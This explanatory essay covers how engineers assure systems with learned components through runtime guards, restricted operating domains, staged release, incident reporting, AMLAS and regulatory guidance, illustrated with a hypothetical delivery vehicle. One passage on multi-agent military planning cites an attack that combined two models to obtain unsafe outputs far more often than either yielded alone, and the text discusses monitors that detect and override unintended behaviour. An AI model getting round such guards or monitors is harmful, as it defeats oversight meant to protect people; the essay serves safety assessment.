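Since testing can't rule out rare surprises, engineers also try to limit their effects. A guard is a simpler subsystem that checks another subsystem's behaviour at run time and can override it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common arrangement that combines a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that determines when the safe controller takes over.

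A guard can prevent harm from a cause that nobody has identified. Suppose the delivery company adds a laser scanner and conventional code that brakes the vehicle whenever a solid object is in its path and within stopping distance. This guard would brake whether the detector had missed someone behind a large parcel, the tracker had lost its count or the computer had fallen behind. It would not have prevented the accident at the speed bump, because the braking itself caused the harm.

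Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested a guard of this kind in a driving simulator. Its conventional laser detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height *y* satisfies:

> y ≥ kx + b

Here *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection method. Since low obstacles become detectable only at short range, the formula also sets a maximum safe speed. For example, if the delivery vehicle's scanner were guaranteed to detect a small child only within 8 metres, the vehicle should travel no faster than 36 × √(8/12), or about 29 km/h. Allowing for reaction time would lower this limit.

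The researchers made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. The car hit it in all ten runs without the guard and in none with it. They then moved the obstacle to the next lane, where it posed no danger. The unguarded car finished its route every time, but the guarded car finished only one run in ten because it kept braking for the obstacle. These results apply to stationary obstacles and working sensors, so they provide little evidence of how the guarded car would respond to a child running into the road.

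A guard must also act while it can still prevent the harm. A safe controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover. If engineers can certify only a small region, the guard has to intervene early and often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this with a system that calculates the region during operation and switches between several safe controllers. In tests that included a physical robot, the system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults.

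Like contracts, guards protect only against harm that someone has defined. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing guards mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, rather than checking whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. The delivery vehicle could stop safely every time and still run out of battery where it blocks a fire station.

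### Partitioning and a restricted operating domain

Partitioning, described earlier, strictly separates resources, for example by reserving memory and computing time for each program. In the case outside the school, the detector would have to stop after 80 of the 100 milliseconds and drop the picture, so the tracker would always have its 20. A dropped picture could still reset the tracker's count, but the team would know to test for that.

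Rushby also recommends disabling functions that a system doesn't need. If the delivery company buys a detector that also interprets cyclists' hand signals, it can block that output so that no other subsystem can depend on it. Partitioning and blocking both reduce the number of interactions the team has to consider, but neither controls effects that travel through the physical vehicle, such as a tilting camera.

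Restricting a system's operating domain keeps it closer to the conditions in which engineers have tested it. If the delivery team had restricted the vehicle to camera angles covered in its whole-vehicle tests, and had fitted a tilt sensor to enforce this, the vehicle could have slowed down and ignored the tracker's distances while the camera was tilted. That might have prevented the false stop, even though nobody had foreseen it.

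The system has to recognise when it leaves its domain, which can be difficult. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a learned detector that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. Its domain covers certain aircraft positions and angles, in clear daylight and good weather. Only 64% of the pictures in an existing training set met the limits on position and angle. The data contained no weather information, so the researchers' monitor could not check that condition.

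A second monitor checks for unfamiliar pictures, and a third checks for signs of error inside the detector. Combining monitors catches more errors but also rejects more pictures that the detector would have read correctly. Rejecting a picture during a landing is itself a disadvantage, because the aircraft must manage without it.

### Staged release

A company can also limit harm by releasing a system to a few users first. Suppose an unforeseen behaviour occurs once in 2,000 trips. If each delivery vehicle makes 20 trips a day, the behaviour would occur about once every 20 days in a fleet of five vehicles and five times a day in a fleet of 500. If the company needs two days to understand an incident and stop the fleet, the large fleet will have about ten incidents in that time, while the small one will probably not have a second.

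Staged release also reduces the evidence needed at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that a new aircraft type initially needs only enough evidence for perhaps the first six months and the few aircraft that will fly then, rather than for its whole operating life. Those months provide evidence for the next stage, with a larger fleet. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the first year involves 100,000 hours of operation. With their tenfold credit, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough.

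Without that credit, the stages have to grow much more slowly. After 3,000 trips without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three. At that rate, the next 3,000 trips would have three failures on average. If the company will accept an average of no more than 0.3 failures in the next stage, that stage can have only 300 trips.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) accepts that developers may be unable to show before release that a self-driving car will be safe enough throughout its life. It proposes releasing the car if its expected safety is acceptable, even though the true risk might be higher, and then using experience on the road to reduce the uncertainty quickly. This is reasonable when the evidence cannot be obtained before release, but other road users bear any extra risk while the company learns.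 The approach therefore depends on the company noticing problems early and being willing to stop.

### Incident reporting

Early notice requires more than crash reports. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to track safety performance indicators and to use field feedback to find and reduce new risks. The delivery company could track how often the laser guard has to brake. A rise from once a week to once a day would show, before anyone was hurt, that something had changed.

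Such figures need careful interpretation. Salako and Muhammad point out that a monitor's intervention changes what happens next, so a safe outcome doesn't show that the intervention was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would probably have happened without it, which requires detailed records from the moments before the monitor intervened.

Reports also help less when surprises are individually rare but very numerous. Suppose there are 10,000 possible surprises, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring on a given trip. Together they affect one trip in 1,000, and repairing the first hundred reduces that rate by only 1%. The company could detect this pattern with a Good–Turing count, because almost every recorded surprise would have occurred only once. It would then know that repairs alone were unlikely to be enough and it needed better guards or a smaller operating domain.

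A report may also need to reach other companies. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security risks in critical infrastructure, finds conventional incident response insufficient when failures can spread through shared models, suppliers and data feeds. If five companies use the delivery vehicle's detector and do not share reports, each could discover the same behaviour through its own accident. The review adds that it can be unclear whether the operator, the supplier or a regulator has the authority to respond.

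### Guarding a learned subsystem or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "dependability approach" for relying on guards. The trustworthiness approach instead relies on evidence from careful training, testing and analysis that the learned part itself behaves acceptably. Many systems need some of both.

Simple guards are attractive because engineers can understand them almost completely, but they tend to be crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorts 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which emergency braking addresses. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing automatic brakes helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at junctions. A learned system might recognise danger earlier and slow down gently.

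Assuring the learned part directly would avoid this crudeness, but current methods don't provide strong enough evidence. Some can prove that small changes to an input will not change a neural network's answer, but Bansal and colleagues report that they do not yet scale to the large networks in modern driving systems. Bloomfield and Rushby add that this stability is not the property people most need, because a stable answer can still be wrong.

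A conventional subsystem can guard against unforeseen behaviour if a simple instrument can measure the danger and a safe response exists. A conventional navigation system, for example, can keep a drone inside a permitted area whatever its learned controller does. Designers can sometimes change the task to make a guard possible, such as by running a shuttle bus on its own track instead of in traffic. On a busy street, no simple guard covers every danger, so the quality of the learned perception still matters.

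Nuclear plants show how the two approaches can be combined. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant begins to leave safe conditions, and a separate, highly assured system shuts it down if necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars, with a second learned system that handles most dangers smoothly and a conventional emergency brake behind it. The second learned system would not need strong assurance, because it would only have to make the crude emergency stops rare enough to tolerate.

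### Whether a guard creates new problems

A guard is one more subsystem, so there are two serious objections to adding one. The guard can fail for the same reasons as the system it checks, and it can interact with that system in new ways.

Shared errors are most likely when a guard uses the same perception as the main system. If the delivery vehicle's guard relied on the tracker, it would miss every pedestrian that the tracker missed. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend different sensors or perception software, but they warn against assuming that the failures will then be independent. Suppose the main system and the guard each fail in 1 in 10,000 situations. If their failures are independent, both fail together in 1 in 100 million. But if all the failures occur in the same difficult 1 in 1,000 situations, where each system has an independent 10% chance of failing, both fail together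 in 1 in 100,000, a thousand times as often. The guard still prevents nine in ten of the main system's failures, but an assessor who multiplied the two overall failure rates would greatly overestimate its value.

New interactions are also common. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* notes that some safety filters cause "chattering", or rapid switching. An emergency stop can lead to a rear-end collision. Uber switched off the Volvo's own braking because it was concerned about such conflicts.

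Making a guard less crude can reintroduce errors it shares with the learned system. Bansal and colleagues let their guard use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries so it would brake less for obstacles in the next lane. The car then finished seven runs in ten instead of one. They argue that this leaves the formal safety guarantee unchanged, because the guarantee never covered faults in lane detection. That is correct, but the new guard might not brake for a nearby obstacle if the lane estimate were wrong, whereas the simpler one probably would. They also tried telling the planner about an obstacle before the guard had to brake. In a separate simulation, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with this warning, and the guard could still stop it if the planner failed to respond.

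The best reply to the objection is that a small conventional guard is much easier to analyse than the learned system it checks. Engineers also tend to notice its side effects early, for example when a car finishes only one route in ten. In such cases the guard replaces an unforeseen dangerous behaviour with a nuisance that engineers can measure. This reply is convincing for a guard with its own sensor and a simple rule, but much less so for one that depends on learned perception. In either case, the team has to repeat its trials with the guard installed, because the system tested on the first 3,000 trips did not include it.

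## What standards and regulators ask assessors to show

An assessor who has a failure rate, a proof or a clean trial record still has to decide whether that evidence is enough. ISO 21448 is unusual because it formally separates known dangers from unknown ones. Most other current documents call for evidence about the whole system but address unforeseen behaviour less directly. Few of these documents are binding: US Directive 3000.09 is official policy within the Department of Defense, but much of the rest is research, advice or voluntary guidance.

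### Hazard analysis of the whole system

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned Adelard's report, dated 4 March 2026, to help it decide how to permit AI safely in nuclear operations. Adelard recommends that engineers analyse the hazards of the whole system before those of the AI component. Its definition of the system includes operators, suppliers and training data as well as the machine. For the delivery vehicle, the system would include the company that retrains the detector and the staff who choose the routes.

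Adelard divides the work into four phases. Analysts first define the system's boundary, then model the system from several viewpoints, such as its architecture, its operators' tasks and its control loops. Next, they question each part of those models using guide words such as "more" and "less". Considering "more" camera tilt might well have led someone to think of speed bumps, but only if one of the models included the tilt. Finally, they decide whether to accept the risk and how often to repeat the analysis as people discover new kinds of AI failure.

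The repetition is necessary because Adelard doubts that the earlier phases can find every hazard. It expects a safety justification to show that engineers have identified and addressed all potential hazards, and that the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. But it thinks the opacity of a trained model undermines any claim to have identified them all. An earlier study by the consultancy Frazer-Nash, for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, found that emergent behaviour makes it difficult to identify every hazard.

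Adelard suggests three claims that engineers could make instead of trying to prove the AI component reliable:

- The rest of the system can tolerate the component's failures.
- The component could cause a hazard, but other subsystems or people will prevent it.
- The component could cause a hazard, but using it prevents or reduces more serious risks.

The first claim offers the best protection against unforeseen behaviour if it holds for every possible output, because engineers then don't have to predict which outputs will occur. Adelard's example is an AI component that adjusts control settings within a range where every combination is safe. Adelard points out that a random number generator would also satisfy the claim, so engineers must also show that the component is worth having. The delivery vehicle could not rely on this claim because even an emergency stop, its main safety measure,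 can cause an accident.

The second claim depends on guards or on human supervisors, who need enough time and information to notice a problem and intervene. The third is the hardest to judge for upper-bound behaviour, because the assessor has to compare benefits that people can describe with risks that they can't.

Established safety engineering has the same difficulty. The National Academies say in their 2025 report that safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system and its constraints. Yet many learned subsystems work in "open worlds", where they will encounter new things even within their operating domain. For example, the delivery vehicle could encounter a new type of electric scooter on a dry residential street in daylight.

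The National Academies conclude that such a system must detect novelty and respond appropriately, and that its makers must keep collecting data, retraining the perception software and adjusting the control software. They warn that novelty detection will never be perfect. A network learns only the features that its training requires, so it may treat a new object as familiar if the object differs only in features the network hasn't learned. They suggest that a vehicle should hedge when uncertain, for example by slowing down if it can't identify something 100 metres ahead.

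These measures are sensible, but they mostly concern unfamiliar inputs, which were not the problem at the speed bump. Frequent retraining also means that the system has to be reassessed often.

### From the learned component to the finished machine

The best-known method for arguing that a learned component is safe enough comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, or AMLAS. The SMIRK team followed it to build the safety case for their pedestrian detector. It has six stages:

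1. Engineers set out the safety requirements that the wider system places on the component, and describe that system and its operating domain.
2. They turn these into requirements that they can test on a model, such as SMIRK's maximum miss rate of 7% within 50 metres.
3. They specify, collect and check separate sets of data for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. They train a model and test it internally.
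5. They verify the model with data that its developers did not use, such as SMIRK's pictures of new human figures.
6. They install the model in the wider system, test it there and plan how to handle its errors in use.

Each stage produces evidence and part of an argument that the component meets the safety requirements set for it in the system-level analysis.

AMLAS leaves that earlier analysis to the system-level safety case. Someone else has to identify the vehicle's hazards, decide how much each subsystem should contribute to controlling them, and show that the resulting requirements are sufficient. SMIRK's two collisions show that this is a substantial task. The sixth stage could reveal lower-bound behaviour, such as missed stops, if the tests include people whom the detector repeatedly misses. But the AMLAS argument for the delivery vehicle's detector could have remained valid after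 the accident at the speed bump, because the detector had met its requirements.

Guidance from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, covers more of the machine. Its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, in the January 2022 edition, groups objectives at three levels:

| Level | Main concern | Example from the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Preventing faults in an algorithm, its software and its hardware | The detector finds pedestrians in pictures |
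| Architecture | Tolerating faults when computations become part of a larger system | The tracker copes with missed detections |
| Platform | What the finished machine should and should not do | The vehicle stops for people without blocking a fire station |

The 2022 edition also maps the AMLAS objectives onto its own, which should help a team see what its AMLAS evidence leaves uncovered.

The four headings at the platform level are interacting items, people, the environment and the specification of behaviour. "Interacting items" is the natural heading for asking what happens when two delivery vehicles meet in a narrow street. Interactions inside the vehicle, such as those between the detector and the tracker, fit better at the architecture level. Fleets are harder to place, because the club generally uses "platform" to mean a single vehicle. An assessor working through the objectives for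 one Waymo car could easily have missed the backlog that formed when hundreds of cars needed help.

One of the Safety Critical Systems Club's architecture objectives requires the system to tolerate inputs inconsistent with those used in training, even if nobody has predicted them. The Club expects users to provide evidence for each objective or argue that a superficial treatment is enough. It admits that the objectives have more support from theory than from practice.

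### Why tests of the parts may not add up

In their August 2026 paper on military command and control, Richard and colleagues explain why evidence about a system's parts can lose its value when engineers connect the parts. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and asked what each practice assumes about the system under test.

A common assumption is that engineers can build on component tests when they assess the whole system. This works only if a component's tested behaviour is a reliable guide to what it does inside the system, and if engineers can reason about the system from its components and their specified interactions.

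Richard and colleagues argue that both conditions weaken when AI agents work together. One agent's input may be a message another agent has just written, so a tester can't know the input in advance. No specification fixes how the receiving agent will interpret the message. Agents may also share a memory, so one change can affect all of them at once.

In one scenario, separate agents plan a military operation's supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan may be valid on its own but assume a different timetable or different positions for the same forces. The contradiction appears only when a coordinating agent combines the plans, so testing the agents individually can't reveal it. Errors can also seem more credible as one agent after another repeats them. How engineers connect the agents can affect the results about as much as the choice of model.

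The paper cites an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that this was a deliberate attack, not a failure of a working command system. The result still supports their recommendation to attack the assembled system in tests and to reopen its assurance case whenever somebody adds or replaces an agent.

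Even testing the whole system may not show whether a group of agents has really changed. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Testers therefore need to measure this variation first.

The paper proposes four claims for an assurance case about a group of agents: that testers can measure and limit how far the group departs from the component results, observe what passes between the agents, trace failures to their origin, and detect emergent abilities or goals. To support the third claim, testers could insert known errors into messages and record how far the errors spread. For the fourth, the paper suggests monitoring changes in how the agents coordinate and use their tools, but nobody has validated the thresholds for raising an alarm.

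Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from the testing literature and the properties of agents, without running their own tests. They also exclude older kinds of machine learning, such as the delivery vehicle's detector. The vehicle is easier to analyse in one respect, because its detector sends boxes in a fixed format that the tracker always reads the same way. But the first condition can fail there too, as the missed stops show.

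### Unintended behaviour in US weapons policy

US policy on autonomous weapons refers to "unintended" behaviour, which is not the same as unforeseen behaviour. For example, the delivery vehicle's missed stops are unintended, but the team knows about them.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires testing that gives sufficient confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intends. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. This version of the directive took effect on 25 January 2023 and is the most recent one listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

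AI functions in these weapons must also follow the department's ethical principles, one of which requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows "unintended behavior". Unlike a test of anticipated functions, this protection can work even when nobody foresaw the behaviour, but only if someone reacts in time. At the speed bump, a remote operator would have had at most a few seconds to notice the tracker's mistake and cancel the stop.

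Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all non-AI elements, while the chief digital and AI officer sets policy on what counts as a requirement, and as testable, for systems that use AI. This division reflects a difference in how well engineers can specify the two kinds of part, but somebody also has to write requirements for how they work together. The directive does require realistic tests of complete systems, and monitoring to identify when a change in the design or the environment calls for more testing.

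The rules for autonomous weapons may change. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the Pentagon's definitions need updating because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), a bill introduced on 8 June, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

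### What an assessor can decide

An assessor can accept a system, accept it within limits, ask for more evidence or refuse it. AMLAS and the Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives help a team prepare for this decision but do not determine the outcome. Richard and colleagues also leave the decision to the authority that puts the system into service.

Adelard's report contains grounds for all four decisions. A system is easiest to accept when no failure of its AI component could plausibly cause harm. A fully autonomous robot might be acceptable within limits, such as inside an enclosed space. Retraining a component requires more evidence. Adelard thinks engineers are unlikely to be able to justify a component that keeps learning in service, and that some highly critical uses probably rule out AI.

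The Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt, including certain operator-supervised weapons that defend against sudden attacks and select and engage only equipment. An approval covers particular algorithms, missions, targets and environments, and a substantial change to any of these can require a new review.

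Richard and colleagues describe the decision to use an agentic system as a continuing one, with stated conditions under which the evidence expires and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. They also find that current evidence can support narrow claims, such as those about one role in one context, but not broad claims about the whole system.

None of these documents sets separate decision rules for the two bounds. The following would be reasonable:

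| Decision | Lower-bound behaviour | Upper-bound behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Even the highest plausible rate is tolerable | Nothing the system can do would cause serious harm |
| Accept within limits | The rate is tolerable in some conditions | Trials cover some conditions, and guards or a small fleet would limit the harm |
| Require more evidence | Some plausible rates are tolerable and others are not | The trials are too short for the proposed use |
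| Refuse | Even the lowest plausible rate is intolerable | A surprise could be catastrophic, and no limit would prevent it |

No trial will show that the list of hazards is complete, so an assessor could go on asking for more evidence about upper-bound behaviour for ever. The assessor should therefore say in advance how much evidence will be enough for the next stage. Refusing every system that might do something unforeseen would rule out almost any complicated machine, so for upper-bound concerns the most sensible decision will often be to accept the system within limits.

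### Two entries for the delivery vehicle

Suppose an assessor is reviewing the delivery vehicle before its first week of service, when nobody has thought about speed bumps. The company has agreed that the vehicle may fail to register at most one pedestrian in 5,000, not counting any help from the laser guard. Continuous recordings show that the chance of one miss following another is between 0.8 and 0.9. The assessor might record the two concerns like this:

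| | Lower-bound concern | Upper-bound concern |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The vehicle does not stop because the detector's misses cluster | Any dangerous behaviour missing from the hazard list |
| Records checked | The team's hazard list and test reports, with their dates | The same records |
| Subsystem evidence | The detector misses 1% of pictures, and the tracker needs three detections in a row | Reviewers found no further hazards implied by the results |
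| Whole-system evidence | A simulation gives between one failure in 8,400 pedestrians and one in 820 | 3,000 trips had no dangerous failure, so the 95% confidence limit is 1 in 1,000 trips |
| Main weakness | The result depends heavily on how misses cluster | All the trips were on level streets |
| Decision | Require more evidence | Accept within limits |
| Conditions | Show that the rate is below one in 5,000 | At most 300 trips, on similar streets, with the laser guard and only at tested camera angles |
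| Review again if | The detector, tracker or camera changes | Any part changes, or the vehicle does something new |
| Owner | The head of perception | The head of operations |

The vehicle can't enter service until the team has dealt with the first entry. More recordings might narrow the range enough. Otherwise, the team could stage encounters with dummies that represent the pedestrians the vehicle will meet. By the rule of three, it would need about 15,000 encounters without a missed stop, which would take 1,250 hours at five minutes each. The team could also improve the detector or change the tracker's rule, then repeat the simulation.

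The second entry describes no particular behaviour, but its limit on camera angles would probably still prevent the false stop if a tilt sensor enforced it.

Suppose the company had left out that condition, and the vehicle made the false stop on its hundredth trip in service. The assessor would open a new lower-bound entry for stops at speed bumps, and the team would start measuring how often they happen. The upper-bound entry would stay open, with weaker evidence. After one dangerous failure in 3,100 trips, the confidence limit would be about 1 in 650. If the company still accepted an average of no more than 0.3 failures in a stage, the next stage would be limited to fewer than 200 trips.
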